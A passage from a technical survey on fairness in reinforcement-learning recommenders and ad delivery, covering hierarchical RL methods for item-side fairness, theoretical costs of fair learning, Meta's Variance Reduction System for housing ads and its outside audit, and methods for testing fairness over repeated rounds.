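Removing one part of the method at a time gives mixed support for the claim about distorted states. On KuaiRand with the 30-item limit, the hierarchical policy without cleaning had a gap of 0.311, compared with 0.011 for the full method, although its results varied greatly between runs. On KuaiRec, the policy without cleaning had a gap of only 0.013. With the 50-item limit on KuaiRec, cleaning increased the gap from 0.016 to 0.044. The direct penalty on popularity seems to be enough without cleaning in some settings.

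### A simulator that rewards fairness

KuaiSim normally models how users respond to videos, but Lu and colleagues added a rule that ends a session early if the system keeps recommending popular ones. Part of the gain from fairness therefore comes from the test's design.

*Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a precise version of this rule. In most of its tests, a session ends after three videos in a row from the most popular 20%. Suppose users click on popular videos with probability 0.9 and on others with probability 0.5. Without the rule, showing 30 popular videos would bring 27 clicks on average, and replacing every third one with a less popular video would bring 23. With the rule, showing only popular videos brings 2.7 clicks before the session ends, while the mixed sequence still brings 23.

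A recommender that chose videos at random would also do well on session length. It would take 155 recommendations on average to show three popular videos in a row, so most sessions would reach the limit of 30 or 50. Neither paper compares its results with a random recommender.

DSRM-HRL's advantage is smaller in reward per recommendation, which depends less directly on the rule. With the 30-item limit on KuaiRec, it earned 0.917, compared with 0.828 for SAC4IR. With the 50-item limit, it earned 0.870 on KuaiRec, compared with 0.865 for SAC4IR, and 0.848 on KuaiRand, compared with 0.847 for DNaIR. Its higher total reward with the 50-item limit therefore came almost entirely from longer sessions.

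The rule might describe real users, but the evidence is indirect because the data behind DORL's quitting rule concerned repeated categories, not popular videos. A feed can repeat categories without showing popular videos, and vice versa. A convincing test would compare the methods with the rule switched off, or measure how live users respond to a series of popular items.

### Guiding users towards less popular items

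Xia and colleagues also use two policies, but theirs are designed to change what users want. They argue that suddenly showing unfamiliar items to people who prefer popular ones drives those people away, so the system should lead them gradually toward unfamiliar items.

In HRL4PFG, the upper policy chooses a target every few steps. The target is an imaginary, less popular video, described in the same numerical form as real videos. The upper policy earns reward for users' positive responses and for the unpopularity of the videos shown. The reward for unpopularity, called the fairness reward, is $-\log(\text{pop})$, where $\text{pop}$ is the share of users who responded well to the video. It is 0.69 for a video that half of users liked and 4.6 for one that 1% liked.

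The lower policy chooses among the videos closest to the target. Its reward is

$$r_t=r_t^{a}+\lambda_g\big[\,\|p_t-g_t\|-\|p_{t+1}-g_t\|\,\big]$$

where $r_t^{a}$ is the user's response, $p_t$ is the system's summary of the user's preferences, and $g_t$ is the target. If a recommendation moves the summary from a distance of 5 to a distance of 4, the policy earns an extra $\lambda_g$. The method worked best with $\lambda_g=0.1$ and a new target every three steps.

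With sessions of up to 30 recommendations, HRL4PFG earned a total reward of 30.0 on KuaiRec, compared with 17.4 for the next best method. On KuaiRand, the totals were 10.0 and 6.2. Exposure remained extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.982 on KuaiRec, compared with 0.990 to 0.997 for the other methods. The coefficient would be 0.982 if 60 of the test set's 3,327 videos shared all the exposure equally.

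The results for SAC4IR, which is based on an entropy bonus, show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. It had the second-highest total reward in Lu and colleagues' test on KuaiRec, behind the new method, but the lowest of all eight methods in Xia and colleagues' test on the same data.

The main objection to HRL4PFG is that it deliberately steers people's preferences. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation learned to do this by itself, whereas HRL4PFG's designers built the influence into the reward. Their aim may be better, but users have not agreed to be influenced, and a gradual change is harder for them to notice. Zhang and Wang warn that tampering creates another fairness problem if it affects some users more than others, and they say that how to combine long-run fairness with protection from tampering is an open question.

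Every recommender influences tastes, and one that keeps showing popular items isn't neutral either, as Xia and colleagues could point out. But that doesn't justify rewarding a system for changing users' tastes. A platform can often help less popular creators by finding users who already like that kind of work, as Kwai's creator-side system tries to do.

It is also unclear whether the method changes anyone's tastes. The summary $p_t$ comes from the user's most recent interactions, so recommending videos near the target can move $p_t$ even if the user's tastes stay the same. The experiments did not measure tastes separately and involved no real users.

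### Which causes each method can reach

These methods act on different parts of the system, so each can address only some of the causes of unfairness.

| Method | What it can correct | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness reward or exposure limit | A reward that ignores how exposure is divided | Unfairness between groups that the designers did not define |
| Controller | Large gaps in exposure that come from small differences in score | Prejudice in the clicks used to estimate merit |
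| Entropy bonus | Arbitrary choices between equal items, and too few trials of uncertain ones | Poor service to a group of users |
| State cleaning | Records of taste that mostly reflect past exposure | Tastes that left no trace in the records |
| Gradual guidance | Demand concentrated on a few popular items | The underlying reward for engagement |

An entropy bonus or an exposure limit can also improve the data by showing neglected items more often. FairCo does this only for groups it has identified as behind. It relies on inverse-propensity weights, so a platform that uses it may also need to add random showings of items near the bottom of a long list.

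Methods that plan ahead could, in principle, learn to account for creators who leave or users whose tastes change, but only if the training environment includes these effects. A controller doesn't need to model them, but it acts after a shortfall occurs and can't make it up to a creator who has already left.

None of the methods in the table sets a minimum quality of service for small groups of users. Robust optimisation addresses that problem more directly. If a scoring model gives some items high scores for everyone, subtracting each item's average score addresses the cause.

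### The cost of being fair while learning

A separate question is whether a system can be fair during learning as well as afterwards. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, define a fair learner as one that never favours a worse action over a better one. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the true long-term reward of action $a$ in state $s$, then with high probability the learner must satisfy

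$$Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a')\ \Rightarrow\ \Pr(a\mid s)\ge\Pr(a'\mid s)$$

at every step. Two equally good actions must therefore have equal probabilities, and a learner that can't yet tell which is better must choose between them at random.

The best policy can satisfy this condition, but learning it may take an extremely long time. Jabbari and colleagues describe a chain of states with two actions, one that moves a step forward and one that returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the learner reaches the last state, it has no evidence about whether moving forward is better, so the condition requires it to choose both actions with equal probability. With 20 states, it needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about a million steps on average, while a learner without the condition could reach the end in 19 steps.

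With $n$ states and $k$ actions, learning time can grow as $k^n$. It still grows exponentially with the number of states if equally good actions may have slightly different probabilities. The other relaxation forbids favouring one action over another only when the favoured action is worse by more than a fixed margin. The algorithm for this version, Fair-E³, explores at random until it has enough data on a state, then chooses only among actions whose long-term reward is close to the best.

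Fair-E³'s learning time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, and Jabbari and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. With $k=2$ actions, $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is about a thousand at $\gamma=0.9$ and about a million at $\gamma=0.95$. The long horizons that help new creators would therefore make this kind of fairness take much longer to learn.

These are worst-case results, but a real recommender can learn about one item from similar ones. The definition also treats long-term reward as merit, so if the reward favours one group, a learner can satisfy the definition and still be unfair to the other. Zhang and Wang doubt that this definition is very relevant to recommenders, because it does not concern the treatment of protected groups.

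*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) obtains a more encouraging result by limiting total unfairness instead of judging every choice. Its algorithm, L-UCBFair, starts without information about how people will react to its decisions. It aims to maximise total reward over an episode of fixed length while keeping a total fairness score above a minimum. Over $K$ episodes, it guarantees with high probability that both the total lost reward and the total shortfall in fairness grow no faster than $\sqrt K$. With 100 times as many episodes, the limit on the average shortfall per episode is ten times smaller.

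The guarantee requires that some policy meets the fairness target with room to spare, that the learner can observe the whole population's state, and that rewards and changes in the population follow a linear form. Because these assumptions often fail, the team also tested R-TD3, an ordinary deep RL method that has no guarantee and gives fairness more weight as an episode goes on. The simulations covered decisions such as approving loans, but not recommendations. Both methods led to higher qualification rates than policies that considered only the present. One of those policies made less fair decisions over time even though it included a fairness penalty.

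The guarantee also sums fairness across episodes, so a surplus in later episodes can cancel a shortfall in earlier ones. The earlier and later episodes may affect different people, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that unfairness during learning may be hard to justify to those who experience it.

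## Advertisement delivery and Meta's correction system

Most tests of the corrections above used simulated users or old data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, deployed one correction after the US government accused it of discrimination. In Meta's system, an offline-RL controller influences which users see housing ads. Ads differ from videos and songs because an auction decides which ad each user sees.

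### How a neutral ad gets a skewed audience

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the auction. An advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Whenever someone in that audience is about to reach a slot for an ad, the ad competes with all the others aimed at that person, and the one with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality}$$

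The bid is what the advertiser would pay for a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click, and the quality score reflects signals such as how often people hide the ad.

Suppose an employer aims a job ad at equal numbers of men and women and bids $2 per click. Meta correctly predicts that 2% of either group would click, so, ignoring ad quality, each showing is worth 4 cents. But shops compete hard for female customers, and the best rival ad is worth more than 4 cents in 70% of women's ad slots but only 40% of men's. The job ad therefore wins 30% of women's slots and 60% of men's. If both groups have the same number of slots, two thirds of the job ad's showings go to men, even though the employer targeted both groups equally and Meta's predictions were correct.

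Predictions can skew delivery even when rival advertisers value everyone equally. If the best rival ad is always worth 3.5 cents and Meta predicts a click rate of 2% for men and 1.5% for women, the job ad is worth 4 cents for men and 3 cents for women, so it wins every auction for men and none for women. The lower prediction may be a mistake, which better data could correct, or women may really click less. In Meta's example, women show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in physics, and clean data would preserve that difference.

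Two studies from 2019 helped separate these causes. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it at men and women alike. About 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute it to price. Young women are expensive to reach because other advertisers compete to show them ads, so an algorithm that spends a budget cost-effectively will buy more views from men. But the researchers could not observe Facebook's predictions and tested only one ad, so they can't rule out that predictions also contributed.

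In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues compared ads with different content by running them at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all of them faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that pairing ads in this way separates the platform's part in the skew from the advertiser's targeting.

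An ad's content could affect delivery through users' reactions or through Facebook's predictions. To separate these effects, Ali and colleagues made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that the skew came from automatic predictions rather than from people's responses to those ads. The predictions may still have reflected real differences in what men and women had clicked before. The team also found that ads with smaller budgets reached a higher share of men, which fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

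### The 2022 settlement

Meta first restricted how advertisers could choose their audiences. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, it stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. It also replaced a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers with a version that ignored those three characteristics. An audit that Imana and colleagues cite found that the new tool's audiences were still demographically biased.

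In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics to determine who saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and stop using the similar-audience tool for housing ads. It also had to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which corrects ad delivery.

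The settlement covers only housing ads, but ProPublica reported that Meta would also apply the system to job and credit ads. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that the agreement showed that removing algorithmic bias had always been feasible and only required the will to do it.

### What the system measures

The VRS compares two distributions. The delivery ratio is the share of an ad's impressions (showings) that went to a particular group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad impressions that the ad's target audience received on Meta's services in the previous 30 days. The variance of an ad is half the sum of the absolute differences:

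$$V=\frac12\sum_g\big|\text{Delivery}_g-\text{Eligible}_g\big|$$

If the eligible ratio is 50% for each gender, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is $\frac12(0.1+0.1)=0.1$. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would bring it to zero. This "variance" is unrelated to statistical variance. Meta calculates its measure separately for gender and for race, with four racial groups: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

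The eligible ratio counts past impressions, not people. Suppose an audience contains 1,000 men who each saw 300 ads last month and 1,000 women who each saw 200. The eligible ratio is then 60% men and 40% women, so an ad shown equally to both would have a variance of 0.1. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier ad delivery in this way.

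Separate measures for gender and race can also miss discrimination against people in a particular combination of groups. If the eligible ratio is 25% each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, an ad shown only to Black men and White women, in equal numbers, has zero variance on both measures. Ebadolahi notes that the VRS addresses neither such cases nor discrimination by disability or national origin.

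### How the controller changes bids

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the controller that Meta built. Each time a housing ad enters an auction, the controller receives a state with two parts. The first is a summary of the user's past behaviour, which another model produces without using gender or race as an input. The second shows which groups have so far received more or less than their eligible share of the ad. This second part contains only the direction of each gap, so the controller responds the same way to a gap of one percentage point and a gap of twenty. FairCo, by contrast, raises a neglected group further when the shortfall is larger.

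The action is either to raise the ad's bid or to leave it alone. Because Meta measures variance only after every $k$ impressions, the reward arrives at the end of each batch:

$$R=-\sum_g \Delta n_g\,\text{sign}(v_g)$$

Here $\Delta n_g$ is the number of impressions that group $g$ received in the batch, and $v_g$ is its delivery ratio minus its eligible ratio at the start. If women's delivery ratio starts below their eligible ratio and the batch delivers ten impressions to women and five to men, the reward is $10-5=5$.

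The reward depends on who received the $k$ impressions. It does not account for what they cost, how long they took to deliver, or whether they reached ten different women or one woman ten times.

Timmaraju and colleagues trained the controller offline in a simulator that re-ran logged auctions with randomly adjusted bids. They kept batches in which every impression followed a raised bid, and trained a neural network $f$ to assign each impression a value, with the values in each batch adding up to that batch's reward. The controller raises a bid whenever $f$ is positive. Planning ahead is unnecessary because the controller's actions do not affect which user appears next.

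With two groups, an impression is worth +1 if the user belongs to the group that is behind and −1 otherwise. If $p$ is the probability that the user belongs to that group, given their behaviour, the impression's average value is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. The controller should therefore raise the bid when $p$ is above one half. It never receives anyone's gender, but its training rewards it for inferring from behaviour which users probably belong to the group that is behind. Meta acknowledges that the behaviour summaries probably correlate with demographics, but says that many other things influence them too.

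Meta trained one controller for gender and another for race. The system raises a bid only if both controllers select an increase, and it always uses the same multiplier. Suppose an ad has a bid value of 4 and a quality score of 1, and the strongest rival has a total value of 7. The ad would need a bid multiplier of $(7-1)/4=1.5$ to tie. Meta calculated this multiplier for many past auctions and chose a value large enough to bring a housing ad to the top in about 40% of them.

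A second version of the system lowers the bid whenever the first version would leave it unchanged. As Timmaraju and colleagues describe it, this would include cases where the controllers disagree. If women and Black users were both behind, for example, the system would lower the bid for someone whose behaviour suggested he was a Black man.

### Privacy noise and estimated race

To prevent anyone from working out an individual's gender or race from the measurements, Meta adds random noise to each group's count in every batch, a technique called differential privacy. One form that Timmaraju and colleagues give uses normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of

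$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

where smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\sigma$ is about 6.2 impressions, a large error in a batch of 15. Over 100 batches, some of the noise cancels out. The standard deviation grows to about 62, which is only 4% of the 1,500 impressions.

These values are illustrative. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta has not published its $\epsilon$ or $k$, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a discrepancy comes from noise or from biased delivery. Larger batches would protect privacy better but leave fewer opportunities for the controller to make corrections. With $k=15$, an ad with 15,000 impressions gets 1,000 batches, while one with 150 gets ten.

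Most users state their gender when they open an account, but Meta does not ask for their race. It estimates the racial mix of an audience with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census statistics on surnames and ZIP codes. Errors in these estimates can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half White, 40% of an ad's impressions go to Black users, and the method misclassifies one person in five from each group as belonging to the other. The measured Black share is then $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2=44\%$, so a variance of 0.10 appears as 0.06.

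### Meta's results and the compliance targets

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions of the system in the simulator and then in a two-week live experiment. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, among ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Version | Simulation, gender | Simulation, race | Live, gender | Live, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
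| Raises bids only | 84% | 51% | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

These are relative reductions, so if 20% of ads were initially above the threshold, a 76% reduction would leave 4.8% above it. The live results were worse partly because the simulator did not reproduce real auctions exactly, and partly because of the infrastructure a live service needs. Meta mentions, for instance, that measurements reach the controller late. Improvements usually took two weeks to level off.

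Meta then applied the VRS to all housing ads in the United States. The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of these ads whose variance must stay within a limit:

| Size of ad | Gender, 5% limit | Gender, 10% limit | Estimated race, 5% limit | Estimated race, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

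A less strict standard is reasonable for ads with few impressions, because chance affects them more. If an ad has an even eligible ratio and each impression is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, its variance will exceed 5% about 8% of the time with 300 impressions and 0.2% of the time with 1,000.

A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months. It recalculates the variance and coverage from summary data Meta provides and compares them with the targets. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that Guidehouse found the system had met the agreed standards. Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse can't inspect Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. Meta also proposes and pays the reviewer, although the Justice Department must approve the choice.

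### An outside test with paired campaigns

Imana and colleagues ran six test ads that they expected to have a skewed audience: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. They ran two copies of each for 24 hours with a budget of $20 per copy, and labelled one copy as a housing ad to switch on the VRS. They tested gender and race separately and ran each test three times, which gave 36 pairs.

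The team used North Carolina voter records to build audiences with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta reports the location of people who saw an ad but not their race, so for the race tests the team selected Black voters from some areas and White voters from others.

The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the VRS, but below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15 of those. For gender, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the VRS, so there was less to correct.

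The team could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so it estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS switched on. If those ads had similar audiences, this method makes the system look good almost by definition. But the similarity is also evidence of a correction, since ads for hair products and golf would normally attract different people.

On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. Meta says in its white paper that changing the multiplier does not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the price also depends on rival ads. The cost likely rose in these tests because the system bids for expensive slots for one group while passing up cheaper slots for another.

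The two copies of each ad ran on separate audiences so they would not compete with each other. They may therefore have competed against different ads, so individual pairs are less reliable than the overall average. The table shows how the VRS changed the number of people the hair-product ad reached. The race and gender columns come from separate tests.

| Repetition | Black users | White users | Women | Men |
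|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −113 | +165 | −78 | −13 |
| 2 | −268 | −36 | −202 | −126 |
| 3 | −221 | +41 | −121 | −2 |

In four of the six tests, both groups were worse off, which Imana and colleagues call levelling down. The term means making outcomes more equal by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. For example, if an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, the platform could even out the audience by showing the ad to 200 fewer men and no more women.

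The system seemed weaker outside housing. The team also ran the hair-product ad with job and credit labels, for which Meta applied the VRS voluntarily. Black users received 55–60% of the impressions under these labels, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% without the VRS. These results suggest that the voluntary version did not meet the standard for housing, but they come from only one ad with three repetitions per label.

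### What the settlement allows

The settlement allows levelling down because its targets concern only the proportions of an audience. Imana and colleagues recommend requiring that total impressions not fall when the VRS is on.

The targets also count impressions rather than people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender receives half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men saw the ad. Counting the people reached in each group would reveal the problem.

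Finally, an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. The 81% target for race lets Meta leave any 19% of ads above the limit. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total and found that the largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, compared with about 19% for a random 19% of ads. They propose separate targets for large and small advertisers.

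This last weakness is hypothetical. The team has no evidence that Meta exempts large ads, and it assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ones. Meta also expects the VRS to work better on large ads because they give it more batches to learn from.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues then tested whether a simpler method could avoid the extra cost. They split $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in each group examined, at a lower cost per person.

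Spending the same amount on each group can produce unequal audiences. If reaching 1,000 people costs $8 for men and $10 for women, spending $10 on each group reaches 1,250 men and 1,000 women, so the audience is 56% male. Meta could correct this by adjusting the budgets, but the number of campaigns grows with every characteristic, and two genders and four racial groups already require eight campaigns.

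Advertisers could not themselves use budget-splitting for housing ads, because Meta forbids them to target these ads by gender or race. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using estimated race as it does now. The team therefore presents budget-splitting as evidence that reaching a fairer audience can cost less than it does under the VRS, not as a finished replacement for that system.

### Meta's position and the end of court oversight

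Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains that the VRS reduces variance whatever its cause. The system therefore does not need to determine whether the variance comes from prices, predictions or users' own interests. In the white paper, Meta expects the VRS to reduce variance substantially but imperfectly, and describes the eligible audience as the baseline it agreed with the government.

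The company also questions whether that baseline is always right, because it ignores differences in interest. If one group is much less interested in a certain kind of job, showing it more of those ads could displace ads for jobs it would prefer. But the interests Meta predicts from past clicks may reflect unequal opportunities, as in its own example of women and physics. Meta asks whether interests that people state directly should be treated differently. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads.

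Meta also warns that if it acts alone, advertisers may move to platforms without such safeguards. The higher costs in the outside test would give them a reason to leave, so a cheaper correction would benefit Meta as well as its users.

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, but it is unclear whether oversight ended on schedule or whether Meta still runs the VRS. ConductAtlas (2026), which logs changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta still had a special category for housing ads in September 2026. The VRS switches on when advertisers use that category, but the category also restricts targeting, so Meta could keep the category after turning the VRS off.

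## Testing over time, documentation and legal duties

Under the US settlement, an outside reviewer checks Meta's housing ads every four months. Most researchers test a recommender only once. They hide part of a log, train the system on the rest, and measure how well it serves each group on the hidden part. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested offline without updating the model. Such a test can detect existing unfairness but not unfairness that develops as the system runs.

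### What a single test misses

In 2020, Google released simulation tools for studying this problem. Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym* that a held-out test has two weaknesses when a system influences its own data. First, the data is incomplete. A log of loans, for example, doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Second, decisions change later data, since repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it.

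Google researchers simulated bank lending to two groups, one of which started with lower credit scores. They compared a bank that maximised profit with one that had to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group, a rule called equality of opportunity. Under this rule, the disadvantaged group received many more loans but also defaulted more, so the gap in credit scores grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Whether the rule helped the group therefore depends on whether one measures access to loans or credit scores.

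The simulation also showed that a system can be fair in every round but unfair overall. Suppose a bank approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. Group A has 100 such applicants each year, so the bank approves 70% of them over the two years. Group B has 20 in the first year and 180 in the second, so the bank approves 86%.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) extends this work to a bank that uses RL and a population that reacts to its decisions. Equality-of-opportunity rules left between a fifth and a quarter of each group without any loan, and the disadvantaged group's access kept falling. Only a rule based on what happened to people, rather than on what the bank decided, kept access fair between groups, within groups and over time.

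### Equal exposure, unequal networks

How much exposure to give each group is also a decision, and equal exposure can hide unequal results. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a social network that suggests people to connect with. Of its 1,000 members, 65% belonged to a majority group, who started with 30% more connections on average. Members with larger networks looked at suggestions more often, and two people were more likely to connect if they had contacts in common or similar profiles.

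Without any correction, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure, and its lead in connections doubled to 60% after 2,500 steps. When the team required equal exposure per person, the majority's share fell to 66.3%, which would have satisfied an auditor who checked only exposure. But the gap in network size still grew, though more slowly, and the average minority member ended up with only about two more connections than without the rule.

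Another rule gave both groups the same average chance of gaining a connection when the system suggested them. It worked as intended, but majority members still accounted for 68.7% of the people in new connections. They looked at suggestions more often and connected with more of the people they saw.

A gap can arise even if everyone uses the feature equally. Akpinar and colleagues show this with a version of the urn model in which each newcomer makes one connection. Suppose the minority makes up 35% of members and 35% of suggestions. Newcomers accept a suggestion from their own group with probability 0.7 and from the other group with probability 0.3, and they keep getting suggestions until they accept one. The probability that a minority newcomer connects with a minority member is

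$$\frac{0.35\times0.7}{0.35\times0.7+0.65\times0.3}\approx0.56$$

For a majority newcomer, the same calculation gives about 0.19. Minority members therefore receive about 32% of newcomers' connections, although they get 35% of the suggestions.

The team chose the strength of each effect in the main simulation, so the results don't estimate the gap on any real network. They do show that an audit should measure both exposure and what people gain from it.

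Even equal results may not last. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups with equal advantages and finds that chance alone drives them apart before they converge again. If network effects give one group a very small advantage, the separation can persist.

### Whether corrections last

The evidence on popularity bias is more encouraging. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated eight non-RL recommenders over 50 rounds, using four public data sets of film, music and product ratings. In each round, each recommender retrained and showed every user 30 items, and the user picked one at random.

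The team tested two ways of re-ranking the recommendations. xQuAD promotes items outside the group of bestsellers that accounts for 80% of interactions, while Calibration matches the popularity of recommended items to the popularity of items in the user's history. On a MovieLens data set with an average of 96 ratings per user, both methods reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but only high settings had a notable effect. On Epinions, a sparser set of product ratings, they sometimes had little effect even at high settings.

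The Epinions results also depend more on the simulation's assumptions. After 50 rounds, simulated choices make up about 59% of the average user's record on Epinions, compared with 34% on MovieLens. The simulated users pick at random from the list, so they never reject popular items, and an item's position makes no difference. Re-ranking therefore affects their choices only when it brings a new item into the top 30. The study compared popular with unpopular items and did not examine demographic groups.

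Tests of this kind are rare. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 records and found only 24 studies that tested a correction while the model kept updating, 22 of them on recommenders. Fourteen used simulations, seven used live A/B tests, and three used both. Thirteen measured only performance (such as clicks), four only fairness, and seven both. Of the ten studies with a live test, only three measured fairness, so there is little evidence from real users about whether corrections stay fair.

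The review classifies methods without combining their results, so it can't show which correction lasts longest. According to the review, researchers also lack shared simulators and use different measures, which makes results hard to compare.

### A test over repeated rounds

A better test repeats the cycle in which the deployed system makes recommendations, records the responses, retrains and recommends again. To evaluate a correction, engineers would start two versions from the same data, one with the correction and one without, and then train each only on responses to its own recommendations. If the versions shared these responses, each would learn from items that only the other had shown, and the test could understate the difference between them. A live test should also split creators into separate groups, as Kwai's did.

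The test also needs a control group that sees items drawn at random. If a song's click rate stays the same in this group while the main system stops showing it, a loss of appeal can't explain its disappearance. A platform can also mix random items into ordinary feeds, which shows what current users like, whereas a group that always gets random items shows how tastes develop without the recommender. A growing difference between the two would suggest that the recommender is changing people's tastes. Random recommendations make the service worse, as Akpinar and colleagues note, so a platform would want to keep such groups small.

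In a simulation, engineers can control users' tastes. Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, use simple simulated users to separate a recommender's influence from people's preferences. For example, if a simulated user who chooses at random gets more and more popular items, the user's taste can't be the cause. The team applied its method to a large commercial recommender and to MovieLens data. They did not retrain the models during a simulated session, so their tests measure the effects of changes in a user's history but not the effects of retraining.

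At each round, engineers should report how many users and creators remain in each group, how much exposure the creators receive and how well the system serves the users. The exposure and service figures should count people who have left as zero. Engineers should report each group's results as well as the gap between groups, so that readers can see when the gap has narrowed because the better-off group is doing worse.

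Engineers should run a simulation many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its chance events, and calculate the gap between items' shares of clicks in each run before averaging. In the Pólya urn, the gap between two equally good items averages 50 percentage points per run. Averaging each item's share across runs first would hide this gap, because both averages would be 50%.

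Detecting rare failures requires more runs. If a system permanently excludes a group in 10% of runs, a test with five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time, and one with ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Holzleitner and colleagues used five runs and Akpinar and colleagues used ten, which is enough to show typical trends but not to rule out rare failures.

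*FairSense* (2025) describes its simulations as "what-if" analysis and warns that their validity depends on the model of the environment. Running more simulations doesn't correct wrong assumptions about how people behave.

### Where a gap comes from

Once a test shows a growing gap, engineers need to know the cause. In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish three sources of inequality: the system's decisions, the environment and the past. They define the gap in long-run benefit as the difference in discounted reward between two groups, then split the gap at each step into a direct and an indirect part.

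The direct part is how much more the disadvantaged group would gain if the environment rewarded it like the other group, with its circumstances and the system's decisions unchanged. If $Z$ is the group, $s$ the state, $a$ the decision and $R$ the reward, the direct effect is

$$\text{NDE}(R)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid Z=1,s,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid Z=0,s,a]\big)\,P(s,a\mid Z=0)$$

Suppose $R$ is the number of followers a creator gains from a video. Every creator gains 10, an established audience adds 20, and a prominent place in the feed adds 30. Viewers are prejudiced, so creators in group 1 gain 5 more than creators in group 0 with the same audience and placement. In group 1, 60% of creators have an established audience, compared with 20% in group 0. The system ignores group membership and gives a prominent place to 80% of established creators and 30% of the others. As a result, 60% of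 group 1 and 40% of group 0 get a prominent place.

| Source of followers | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every video | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Established audience | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Prominent place | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Viewers' prejudice | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 26 | 19 |

The direct effect is 5 followers, and the indirect effect is the other 14. Responsibility for the 6 followers that come from prominent places is harder to assign. The system's decisions produce them, but they would disappear if both groups had equally established audiences. Deng and colleagues attribute the whole gap to decisions only when the environment is fair and both groups start from the same state.

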